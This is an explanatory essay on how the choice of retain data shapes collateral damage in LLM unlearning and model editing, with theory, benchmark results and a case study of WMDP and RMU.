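# How the choice of retain data decides which losses count in unlearning and model editing

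## What retain data is and where it enters unlearning and editing

The knowledge a large language model learns from text is spread across billions of numerical parameters, with no record that anyone could look up and delete. Machine unlearning methods change a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Model editing methods change a trained model so that it gives a new answer on one or more chosen facts. Both need data that represent what must change and some way to represent what must stay the same. Examples used to represent what must stay the same are called retain data. Researchers choose these examples, and their choice affects which losses a method guards against and which losses anyone notices afterwards.

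### Why developers remove knowledge

Deleting a record does not remove what a model has learned from it. In *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, the journalist 王 (2026) reports an example from Shi Zenglin, a professor at Hefei University of Technology. A user deletes a chat, but the model has already learned to connect a person with a birthday and can still give the date in a new conversation.

Privacy law drove most of the early research on unlearning. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and the early motive to rules such as the European Union's "right to be forgotten". Copyright became a motive later, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point to lawsuits such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The other large motive is safety, because developers want models to lose knowledge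 that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. A common test for this is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

A privacy request concerns a person, a copyright claim concerns a book, and a safety request concerns a subject. People don't agree on the boundaries of a subject, which causes problems later.

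Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that an editor knows in advance what the model should answer afterwards, while unlearning removes something without necessarily replacing it. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The edited model should also answer "Rome" when the question is reworded, and its answers about unrelated facts should not change. Editing researchers call this last requirement locality, or specificity, and "unrelated" is as vague here as it is in unlearning. The two fields overlap, and the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that editing methods are widely used as baselines in unlearning experiments.

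### One request, and what surrounds it

Suppose a surgeon who once worked at a small hospital asks a company to make its model forget her. The company writes a few hundred questions and answers about her birth date, her address and a lawsuit. These examples are the forget set. Qiu and colleagues describe this as the usual approach, in which a collection of text samples stands in for a request about a person or a book.

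The surgeon's colleagues have not asked for anything to be removed, and the company wants the model to still identify who runs the cardiology ward. So the company also writes questions about the colleagues, and these form the retain set. If the model can no longer name the hospital's director afterwards, that is collateral damage, the unintended loss of knowledge or ability. The risk depends on entanglement, the degree to which the removed and retained knowledge share the same internal features of the model. Some overlap is likely because the surgeon and her colleagues have a hospital, a town and a medical vocabulary in common.

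The surgeon's husband, another doctor with her surname, and the operation she helped to develop are in neither the forget set nor the retain set.

If an evaluation doesn't check what a model retains after unlearning, a broken model can pass for a successful one. Shi's team asked a model treated with an existing unlearning method which city a person lived in, and it repeated a single word over and over. It gave the same word when asked about the hair colour in a photograph. 王 reports that such a model could score very well if measured only by how little private information it gave away.

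Researchers had long suspected that entanglement makes this kind of damage worse, but the direct test is recent. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on English Wikipedia, using a technique that separated biology from other knowledge to a different degree in each, and then removed biology from all six with three standard methods. At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled models showed more damage on retained text than the most separated ones under every method: about four times as much under two of them, but only 1.3 times as much under the third, with overlapping error ranges. The models had only 254 million parameters, and, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, the training technique may have changed more than entanglement.

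The experiment used articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science only for testing. Unlearning damaged knowledge of these neighbouring subjects more than it damaged the retained text, partly because they were closest to biology and partly because nothing in the training preserved that knowledge.

### The objective

Most unlearning methods train the model a little further, on an objective with two parts:

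total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

In symbols, with θ for the model's parameters, D_f for the forget set and D_r for the retain set:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\ell_f(x;\theta)\right] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\ell_r(x;\theta)\right]$$

A loss is a number that training reduces, and 𝔼 means an average over the examples in the set. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code library for comparing unlearning methods, gives the objectives of nine methods, eight of which include a retain term.

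The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set or answers it in some approved way. The simplest version, gradient ascent, flips the sign of the ordinary training loss, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget text. Other versions reward the reply "I don't know". RMU, the method published with WMDP, instead pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading forget text) towards a random direction.

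The retain loss penalises change on the retain set. In most methods it is the ordinary prediction error on retain examples. In RMU it is the squared distance between the original and changed models' activations on retain text.

The weight α sets how much forgetting the developer will give up to avoid a given amount of change on the retain set. There is no correct value, so people try several; for some methods, Dorna and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5 and 10. A larger α penalizes change on the retain set more heavily but adds no term for anything outside it, so it benefits the surgeon's husband only if the model happens to represent him much as it represents someone in the set.

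"Retain set" has two meanings in this literature. In formal definitions, such as the one in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), it means all the training data except the forget set. In practice, it means the small subset of that data used for training, because the whole is far too large to use. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) observe in *CURaTE* that this subset typically consists of counterexamples to the forget set.

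The subset can be very small. One experiment in *RA²* (2026) used 500 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as retain data, and its smallest condition repeated just 25 of them. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, were 56.6% with 500 passages and 56.0% with 25. On tests closer to the removed subject, some scores rose with the smaller set and others fell. The passages probably have little to do with what MMLU tests, so it is hard to read these results as evidence that 25 passages protect a model's general knowledge.

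### Three points at which someone chooses what to keep

The retain loss is the most visible of these choices, and even a single task can have more than one reasonable retain set. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) studies how to remove one claim made in a scientific paper, and it defines two retain sets. One contains earlier findings that the scientific paper cites, and the other contains background from that paper that is not part of the claim.

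After training, researchers make a less visible choice about which model and which checkpoint (saved stage of training) to keep. Each combination of a method's settings, such as α, the learning rate and the number of steps, produces a different model, and the score used to choose among them reflects a judgment about what matters. The tests reported in the published paper come last.

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made all three choices differently within one project. They aimed to have a language model write forget sets for subjects including biosecurity.

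| Point of choice | What stood for "the rest" in the biosecurity experiments |
|---|---|
| Retain loss | WikiText passages |
| Score for picking settings | A shortened MMLU, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Reported tests | Full MMLU, the same mathematics and trivia tests, and MMLU's college biology and college medicine sections |

The score for picking settings gave equal weight to the percentage drop on WMDP and the average percentage change on the three general tests, so one per cent more forgetting could offset one per cent less general ability. It did not count biology and medicine separately. When Zhu and colleagues applied RMU to a Mistral model with the expert-written forget set, accuracy on the full MMLU fell from 59.6% to 56.9%, but college biology fell from 72.9% to 60.4% and college medicine from 57.8% to 44.3%. We know about these larger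 drops only because they reported the two sections separately. Some other setting might have spared those subjects, but it would have gained almost no advantage in the score for doing so.

Other teams use different selection rules. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) first keeps only the settings that reach at least 90% of the strongest forgetting observed, then picks the one that preserves the most utility on internal data, and only then uses separate utility benchmarks. Dorna and colleagues used the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, which is low if either score is low. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss, ranked first in their comparison, scoring 0.87 overall and keeping 0.79 of the original model's utility. NPO kept 0.99 of the utility but scored only 0.69 because it forgot less. A developer who cared most about preserving utility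 would probably have chosen NPO.

The three choices can also coincide, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. If a model trains on a set of facts and then passes a test on those same facts, the result shows that it kept them but gives almost no evidence about anything else. Earlier studies often trained on the entire retain set, according to *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which instead splits the data so that the test questions are new to the model.

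### The retrained model as a reference

There is a standard that seems to avoid all this choosing. Take the original training data, remove the forget set, and train a new model from the start by the same procedure. The result is the retrained model, and perfect unlearning would produce a model that nobody could tell apart from it. Since training involves chance, formal definitions compare the spread of models that each route could produce. Yoon and colleagues count unlearning as approximately successful if the distance between the two distributions is no more than a set tolerance τ:

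$$\mathrm{Dist}\left(\text{unlearned models},\ \text{models retrained on } D \setminus D_f\right) \le \tau$$

Here D is the full training data and D ∖ D_f is what remains without the forget set.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) counts a loss as collateral damage only if it affects examples outside the forget set and retraining without that set would have avoided it. If the model knew the hospital's anaesthetist only from an article about the surgeon's lawsuit, and that article is in the forget set, a retrained model would not know the anaesthetist either, so by this standard the loss is correct. Yoon and colleagues accept that even broad skills should go if they came from the forgotten data.

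The reference model, retrained without the forget set, may still answer some questions about it, because other documents contain the same facts or because the model can infer them. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, the retrained model scored 0.58 overall, below four of the unlearning methods meant to approximate it.

For large models, though, the reference hardly ever exists. Training one from scratch for each request costs too much, and outside auditors usually cannot see the training data, as Qiu and colleagues point out. Bae and colleagues call the reference a theoretical ideal in most real applications. Dorna and colleagues left retrained models out of their selection score because a developer would not have one.

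Researchers use artificial tasks to get around the need for full retraining. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the best known, a benchmark called TOFU. It takes an existing model, trains it further on 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, and sets the task of forgetting 1%, 5% or 10% of this data. Retraining then means repeating only that short final stage, which takes little compute.

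When the target is a whole subject, having enough money to retrain the model would not settle which examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues separate two goals that are both called unlearning. The first is to undo the effect of particular listed examples, and the reference is well defined as a model retrained without them. The second is to remove the whole concept that the examples illustrate, and the reference would be a model trained without any example of that concept. In practice, nobody may be able to identify all of those examples. For very general abilities, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out.

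Yoon and colleagues show how hard it is to define what a model should forget. Forgetting how to make bombs could mean forgetting only step-by-step instructions, or much of chemistry too. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his life, his novels, quotations or the film adaptations. Each answer leads to a different retrained model, so someone has to decide what the request covers before the reference model can be trained. Neither WMDP nor RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about famous people, has a retrained model to compare with.

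### "Everything else"

Without that reference, researchers state the goal in words. Qiu and colleagues write that the model should no longer memorise the content of the forget set, while "preserving all other content". The forget set is a finite list, but Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the other content cannot be listed, since it covers every fact the model knows apart from the target, and that the retain set therefore defines the effective forget set. This applies even to narrow requests. Their test cases include forgetting the *Challenger* disaster while keeping the shuttle's earlier flights, and forgetting Steve Jobs's medical details while keeping the rest of what the model knows about him.

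Any retain set therefore covers only some of what a model knows, and so does any test of what survived. Which knowledge do the current selections protect, what do they leave out, and how much of what they leave out is lost without showing up in the results?

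## How the retain loss protects some knowledge and exposes the rest

A retain loss is computed only on the retain set, but the same parameters produce all of a model's answers. The effect on other knowledge therefore depends on what the loss compares and how closely that knowledge resembles the examples in the forget and retain sets.

### Three forms of retain loss

GradDiff and many other methods use the ordinary training loss on retain text. For a passage of words $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it is

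$$\ell_r(x;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the word that really comes next. This loss keeps up the probability of the recorded words. It sets no condition on how the model ranks the other candidates, and the original model appears nowhere in it, so the model can go on learning from the retain set while it forgets. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters forget four famous people while it trained on questions about 180 others. With SimNPO, a method that lowers the probability of the forget answers, the utility score rose from 0.497 to 0.724, partly because the questions about the 180 people also counted towards the score. After a rise like that, it is hard to tell from the score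 whether the model lost anything it used to know.

The second form compares the changed model with the original one. At each position in the retain text it takes the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\ell_r(x;\theta) = \sum_{v} p_{\theta_0}(v \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(v \mid x)}{p_\theta(v \mid x)}$$

Here θ₀ denotes the original parameters, x is the text so far, and v ranges over every word the model could produce next. This penalty preserves the original model's whole distribution, including its uncertainty and mistakes. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, point out that this distribution can be the wrong target, because some of the original model's confidence on a retain question may come from the forget set. Suppose the original model, asked who runs the cardiology ward, gives 90% to a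 colleague and 5% to the surgeon who wants her data forgotten. A KL penalty on that question preserves her 5%, which a model retrained without her data might not have.

RMU uses the third form, a squared penalty on changes in internal activations at a chosen layer:

$$\ell_r(x;\theta) = \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

The vector h holds the layer's activations on retain text, which for RMU is usually Wikipedia passages. If neither these activations nor the later layers change, the model's output on that text stays the same.

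The KL penalty and the activation penalty are both at their minimum when training starts, because the model being trained is still identical to the original. Their gradients are therefore zero, and they don't affect the first step. They start to counteract the change only after the model's behaviour on retain text has shifted.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests three forgetting methods on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, each without a retain term, with the next-word loss and with the KL penalty. The retain score averages two kinds of question about neighbouring knowledge, and the original model scored 87.6.

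| Forgetting method | No retain term | Next-word loss | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 79.8 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| NPO | 72.1 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| SimNPO | 77.0 | 78.3 | 78.0 |

Most of the gains are below two points, compared with losses of roughly eight to fifteen, and gradient ascent did worse with the KL penalty. Some of the gains also came with weaker forgetting. SimNPO's score on the knowledge it was meant to remove rose from 44.7 to 52.0 with the next-word loss but barely changed with the KL penalty, so the KL penalty looks like the better choice for SimNPO.

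### Why the damage is local

A linear model makes it possible to work out exactly how a change spreads. It multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds the results, so its prediction is the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩. Take a forget point $x_f$ on which the model has error $e_f$, and use the squared error as the loss. One step of gradient ascent with step size η changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = 2\eta\, e_f\, x_f$$

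The prediction at any other point $x_q$ then changes by

$$\langle \Delta\theta, x_q\rangle = 2\eta\, e_f\, \langle x_f, x_q\rangle$$

At the forget point itself the change is $2\eta\, e_f \langle x_f, x_f\rangle$. When we divide one by the other, the step size and the error cancel:

$$\frac{\text{change at } x_q}{\text{change at } x_f} = \frac{\langle x_f, x_q\rangle}{\langle x_f, x_f\rangle}$$

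Further steps add more multiples of $x_f$, so this ratio stays the same. For a given amount of forgetting, the change at another point therefore depends only on how much its features overlap with those of $x_f$. If there is no overlap (an inner product of zero), there is no change at that point.

Dolgova and Stich, in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compare the result with a retrained model. For linear regression with random noise in the data, they prove that the expected extra squared error at a retained point, after gradient ascent on one forget point, is

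$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \cdot c \cdot \sigma^2$$

plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and c depends on the forget point, the step size and the number of steps, but not on $x_q$. Because the overlap enters as a square, a retained point with twice the overlap suffers four times the extra error.

The second result covers random labelling, which trains the model on the forget examples with labels chosen by coin flip. In a logistic regression model with at least as many features as training examples, the gap between the unlearned model and a retrained one at a retained point has two parts. One comes from weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. The other depends on the part of the retained point that lies in the span of the forget examples, the set of all their linear combinations. If the procedure runs long enough, the average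 prediction approaches 50% everywhere, so running it longer does not bring the model closer to a retrained one.

The third result is the most useful one for choosing retain data. Add the entire retain set to the random-label training, let weight decay shrink towards zero and train to convergence. The model then agrees with the retrained model on every retained training point. But a new question can combine directions from both sets:

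$$x_q = x_R + x_F$$

where $x_R$ is a combination of retain examples and $x_F$ a combination of forget examples. The model's prediction there is

$$\langle\theta_{\text{retrained}}, x_q\rangle - \langle\theta_{\text{retrained}}, x_F\rangle$$

The model has lost what the retrained model would have drawn from the forget directions. This applies to the surgeon's husband, because even perfect scores on the questions about her colleagues would not determine what happens to the model's knowledge of him.

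To test the idea on real networks, Dolgova and Stich trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and removed half the training photographs of couches. They compared several unlearning methods with retraining, averaging over five runs. Gradient ascent left accuracy 1.3 points below the retrained model's on all retained photographs, but 33.1 points below on the retained couches and 18.6 points below on couches the model had never seen. Influence Unlearning, which estimates how the parameters would have differed without the deleted examples, came within 0.3 points of the retrained model on all retained photographs but was 25.0 points below it on the retained couches. These large drops barely change the overall average because couches are only one of the 100 classes.

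The proofs concern much simpler models than these classifiers, and none of these models are language models. But Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. The closer a retain example's activations were to those of the forget set, the more the model's answer changed after unlearning. Their RWKU results also fit this pattern, since NPO without a retain term lowered the neighbouring-knowledge score by 15.5 points but MMLU by only half a point.

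### A worked example with three features

To illustrate what a retain set does, suppose a linear model represents every text by three features: common language, virology and weapon detail. A text about making a biological weapon has all three, so its vector is (1,1,1). General text is (1,0,0), and virology teaching material is (1,1,0).

To make the model forget the weapon text, the developer wants to change its prediction on that text by 6. Many updates would do this, and we assume the training procedure chooses the smallest one that leaves the predictions on all retained points unchanged.

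With no retain data, the smallest update that changes the forget point's prediction by 6 is (2, 2, 2). It points in the same direction as the forget point, as a gradient ascent update does. Virology teaching has only the first two features, so its prediction changes by 2 + 2 = 4.

Suppose we now retain general text. The update can no longer use the first feature, which leaves the direction (0,1,1). To reach 6 at the forget point, the update must be (0,3,3). General text then doesn't change, but virology teaching still changes by 3, which is three quarters of the earlier damage.

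Retain virology teaching as well, and the only direction left is (0,0,1). The update is (0,0,6) and virology teaching does not change.

The table adds a text that nobody thought to retain, a history of weapons programmes with common language and weapon detail but no virology.

| Text | Features | No retain data | General text retained | General text and virology teaching retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
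| Weapon text (to forget) | (1,1,1) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| General text | (1,0,0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Virology teaching | (1,1,0) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| History of weapons programmes | (1,0,1) | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Adding general text to the retain set helps the history a little, because the two share a feature. The history then does worse than with no retain data at all, because once the first two features can't change, the whole change has to go through weapon detail, which the history also uses. A retain set that better protects one subject can therefore do more damage to another.

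A real retain loss penalizes change at the retained points but doesn't forbid it. It adds α times the squared change at those points to the quantity that training minimizes. With α = 1 and only general text retained, the best update in this example is (1.2, 2.4, 2.4), which changes general text by 1.2 and virology teaching by 3.6. Raising α moves these changes towards 0 and 3. With only general text in the retain set, no value of α brings the change in virology teaching below 3, so tuning α is the wrong way to protect it.

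Finally, suppose that the model has no feature for weapon detail, so the weapon text is also (1,1,0). If the developer retains both general text and virology teaching, every permitted update has the form (0,0,c). Its effect at (1,1,0) is zero, so the model cannot forget the weapon text. The same holds for (1,2,0) and any other linear combination of the two retained points. In this extreme case of entanglement, the developer has to give up some of the teaching, give up the removal, or find features that separate the teaching from the weapon text.

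### Swapping the retain data

If damage is local, changing which examples are in the retain set should change which knowledge the model keeps, even when the method and the number of examples stay the same. A few experiments test this directly.

In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used school questions from the ScienceQA dataset to remove physics, chemistry, biology and earth science, one after another, from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The knowledge to keep was language and social science. In the main experiment, the retain set included both subjects, and most methods stayed within about 5 points of the original accuracy on them. Wu and colleagues then kept only language questions in the retain set and tested on social science. Most methods lost around 15 points, while the paper's own method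 lost less than 5.

Their overall score is harder to interpret because it subtracts what remains of the removed knowledge from what remains of the retained knowledge. When they removed all four sciences at once, NPO's score fell from 0.94 with both subjects retained to 0.83 with language alone and 0.79 with social science alone. RMU's rose from 0.77 to 0.82 and 0.92. Better forgetting can raise this score even if retention gets worse, so the rise doesn't show that a narrower retain set preserves more. The test questions also differed between conditions.

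Neither subject is close to the natural sciences, so the swap replaces one distant retain set with another. In a further experiment on WMDP, Wu and colleagues reused the same language and social science questions because WMDP has no suitable retain data of its own. In that experiment, a model could lose a lot of ordinary biology knowledge without changing the retain score.

Cong and colleagues varied distance itself. Their method, EASE, leaves the original model alone and corrects its output with two small assistant models. One learns the forget set together with nearby retain examples, and EASE subtracts its influence. The other learns only the nearby retain examples, and EASE adds its influence back. On TOFU, the benchmark with fictional authors, they filled the "nearby" set with 40 examples chosen in three ways:

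| How they chose the 40 examples | Utility | Overlap with the correct answers on retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Closest in meaning to the forget set | 0.73 | 79.2 |
| At random | 0.26 | 4.1 |
| Furthest in meaning | 0.24 | 3.3 |

The original model's utility was 0.76. With random or distant examples, the system also reproduced less of the forgotten material, but only because it could hardly answer anything. The contrast is large, and probably larger than it would be with an ordinary retain loss, because EASE depends on these examples. If the second assistant learns the wrong material, nothing offsets what the first one removes.

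A smaller change to the labels in the couch experiment gave results that fit the theory. Dolgova and Stich replaced the random labels with the predictions of a small "teacher" model, trained on either the nearest retained photographs, a random selection of them, or the furthest ones. The main model always trained on the full retain set, and its accuracy on retained couches hardly differed, at 97.4%, 97.6% and 96.2%. On new couches, its accuracy was 43.0% with the nearest examples and about 38% with the others, compared with 49.6% for the retrained model. The runs varied by 4 to 6 points, so the advantage of the nearest examples is suggestive at best.

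### Sampling by closeness

Training may use only a small part of a large retain set. In TOFU experiments, Belieni and colleagues had a model unlearn ten authors over five requests, with questions about the other 190 as the retain set. For each request, training made ten passes over 40 forget questions and paired each one with a random retain question, for a total of 400 draws from a pool of 3,800. With gradient ascent and a next-word retain loss, the utility of a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 0.599 to 0.159 over the five requests.

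Xu and colleagues changed the odds of the draw. Their adaptive neighbourhood sampling ranks all retain examples by the distance between their activations and those of the forget set. The distance measure (Mahalanobis distance) allows for the directions in which the forget examples themselves vary. Each example then gets the weight

$$w = 1 + \beta \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha N}\right)$$

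where N is the number of retain examples. Here α is the fraction that counts as near, and has nothing to do with the weight on the retain loss. Training draws examples in proportion to w. In one of their two settings the near group is the closest 10% and β is 3, so the closest examples are almost four times as likely to come up as distant ones. By my arithmetic for that setting, the near group's share of the draws rises from 10% to about 22%.

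Adding this sampling to their reinforcement learning method for unlearning raised the retain score on RWKU from 61.6 to 67.7 with PPO and from 65.3 to 71.1 with GRPO, while the forgetting scores moved by half a point or less. These gains are several times larger than those from adding a next-word or KL term to NPO, although the methods differ too much for a strict comparison. The retain score was still 16 to 20 points below the original model's.

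The method computes the distances only once, before the reinforcement learning starts. Xu and colleagues checked whether the distances went out of date, and found that for 95% of the retain examples they changed by less than 2.8% during training. They also found that counting too many examples as near dilutes the effect, and that weighting the near ones too heavily weakens forgetting.

Dolgova and Stich find the vulnerable neighbours another way. They group the retained examples by similarity to the forget set, apply a single gradient-ascent step to a copy of the model and see which groups lose accuracy. This test doesn't need a retrained model, but both procedures can only rank examples already in the pool.

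### Projecting updates away from retained directions

Ordinary methods let the forget loss damage knowledge the model should keep, and rely on the retain loss to repair it. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) describes this as forgetting and retraining at the same time, and argues that it makes unlearning depend too heavily on the retain set. The alternative is to remove the harmful part of each update before applying it, as in the worked example, where (1,1,1) became (0,1,1).

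A neural network is not linear, but over one small step a similar rule holds, with gradients in place of the points. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, prove that a small update leaves the retain loss unchanged, to a first approximation, exactly when it is perpendicular to the gradients of the retain examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradients of a small batch of retain examples.
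2. Split the forget gradient into a part that lies in the span of those retain gradients and a part perpendicular to it.
3. Discard the first part, whose size also serves as their measure of entanglement.
4. Update the model with the perpendicular part, and add the usual retain gradient to repair any remaining drift.

*Go Beyond Your Means* also projects away from the gradients of a small retain set, since storing gradients for the whole set would take too much memory.

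Most of the 2026 work projects activations instead, which are much smaller than gradients. A layer multiplies its input activations by a matrix. If a change to that matrix gives zero for every retained activation, the layer's output on those inputs stays exactly as it was. The changes that satisfy this condition make up what the papers call the null space of the retained knowledge. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, start from the penalty

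$$\lVert \Delta U\, H_R \rVert^2$$

where ΔU is the change to a small added matrix and the columns of $H_R$ are the retained activations. This is close to RMU's penalty. They then restrict ΔU in advance to directions where the penalty is nearly zero. Their retain set combines texts related to the forget set with WikiText, and for WMDP the related texts are harmless academic ones.

*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) applies the same restriction to small trainable additions to the model's layers, and *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) applies it to the visual part of models that handle both images and text. *Nullify* (2026) corrects activations while the model runs, without any training, and the correction is zero on retained activations by construction.

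In practice, retained activations may leave no direction completely free, so Wang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the retained activations use it less than a set threshold. A lower threshold protects retained knowledge better but leaves less room to forget. If the forget activations have no component in the free directions, no permitted update can change them, which is the (1,1,0) problem again. *KUDA* (2026) reports that strict projection hinders thorough removal when the two kinds of knowledge are entangled, and loosens the restriction with its own threshold. In both methods, the threshold sets the trade-off between forgetting and retention that α set in the ordinary objective.

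Successive unlearning requests also leave less room for new updates. Belieni and colleagues project new updates away from earlier *forget* sets, so that later removals do not disturb earlier ones. In the five-request experiment, this raised the final utility from 0.159 to 0.461, though the model also forgot less. Each request adds protected directions, and when they fill a layer's input space, that layer can no longer change. Protecting more retained knowledge would use up the same space.

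Published results for projection are good on TOFU and mixed on hazardous knowledge. Zhou and colleagues added their projection to SimNPO when unlearning 10% of the TOFU authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A measure of how easily the model reproduces stored answers rose from 0.46 to 0.54 for retained authors and fell from 0.18 to 0.11 for forgotten ones, both improvements. They also tested removing the cybersecurity part of WMDP from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 58.5% on MMLU before unlearning.

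| Forgetting method | WMDP-cyber accuracy, without → with projection | MMLU accuracy, without → with projection |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 24.2% → 23.8% | 47.7% → 49.4% |
| NPO | 34.6% → 36.7% | 54.2% → 55.2% |
| WGA | 24.6% → 38.2% | 25.5% → 55.0% |
| CEU | 24.6% → 24.6% | 26.9% → 26.9% |

WGA and CEU are two other ways of lowering the probability of forget answers. WGA recovered much of its MMLU score, but most of the hazardous knowledge also returned. CEU left the model close to guessing on both tests, with or without projection. GradDiff is the clearest case of a modest gain without any loss of forgetting, though with projection it still finished 9 points below the original model on MMLU. Projection's guarantee holds for small steps and for the retain examples that define the protected directions, and Zhou and colleagues list the need for a representative retain set as a limitation.

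## Case study: removing hazardous biology and hacking knowledge with Wikipedia as retain data

Much of the work on hazardous knowledge, including several experiments described above, uses WikiText as retain data. This practice comes largely from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the WMDP questions and RMU. Its models are now small and old, but the paper is unusually open about its choices of what to keep.

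The first version of the paper, which the Center for AI Safety announced in 2024, had a benchmark of 4,157 questions and a method called CUT, which pushed the model's activations on hazardous text toward a novice's. Li and colleagues then found that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that the direction made no difference. They replaced it with RMU, which uses a random direction, and cut the benchmark to 3,668 questions. The paper's figures below come from this later version.

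### Sorting the knowledge

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels, with examples for each.

| Level | Biology | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as much as possible | General biology, such as what mitochondria do | General computer security, such as what ransomware is |
| Test for and remove | Expert-level virology, such as reverse genetics (rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequence) | Groundwork for finding software flaws, such as reverse engineering |
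| The hazard itself | Instructions for making smallpox | The ability to attack a power grid |

The benchmark contains nothing from the bottom row, because publishing it would help attackers. Its questions come from the middle row and cover knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazard. The method therefore removes a good deal of knowledge that is not itself dangerous, in the hope of removing the dangerous knowledge too. Some evidence suggests that this works. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, one of their test models, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU.

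Academics and technical consultants in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry did the sorting. They first described how an attack would unfold, then wrote questions an attacker would need to answer along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the whole set cost over $200,000. The paper has more than 50 authors, from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and many universities.

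This is a careful way to find out what an attacker needs, but someone who teaches virology would probably start from a different list. Li and colleagues did try to limit the damage to legitimate work by targeting mainly offensive knowledge, since losing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, would make a model less useful to people with good intentions.

### Viral vectors, weapons history and chemistry

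Some of the judgments about value are explicit. Viral vector research accounts for 228 of the 1,273 biology questions. Viral vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, and gene therapy depends on them. The authors acknowledge this benefit but believe that wide public access to information about viral vectors "is unlikely to provide significant value" and could do harm. That may be right for most people, but the public also includes students, and patients who want to understand a treatment they have been offered.

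Li and colleagues also write that developers could safely remove knowledge of historical bioweapons programmes, because the loss would hardly affect general biology or work on countermeasures. That may well be true, but by this standard the history is valuable only if it is useful to biologists. In the worked example with three features, nobody thought to retain text about the history of weapons programmes, whereas Li and colleagues considered this history and listed it for removal.

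They are less confident about removing cybersecurity knowledge, because most of it serves both attack and defence, and they warn that removing it may harm defenders as much as attackers. They consider the biology questions the better target for unlearning, but ran RMU on both subjects. They suggest giving approved users the full model.

Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge. They used the benchmark's 408 chemistry questions only to measure what models know, because they were not sure that the safety benefit of removing this knowledge would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. They went ahead with removing cybersecurity knowledge even though the same kind of doubt applied, so the decision was a matter of degree.

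Li and colleagues were cautious about chemistry and released no forget set for it, so *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) left the subject out of its tests. In November 2026, *Where, What, and How to Forget* nevertheless made chemistry a third unlearning target, alongside biology and hacking. It used 80% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions to find and suppress the knowledge and the other 20% to test whether it was gone.

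### Why they chose WikiText

Li and colleagues first built a retain set for each subject. For biology, they sampled papers across the categories of general biology from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They left out every paper in the forget set and used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of the biosecurity questions. For computing, they collected passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by searching for data structures, databases, computer architecture, operating systems, web development and systems programming.

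They then left both subject sets out of training and used WikiText instead. They found that RMU performed better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text, because similar text let the model relearn what it was supposed to lose, but they give no scores for the comparison. They released the two subject sets for others to try.

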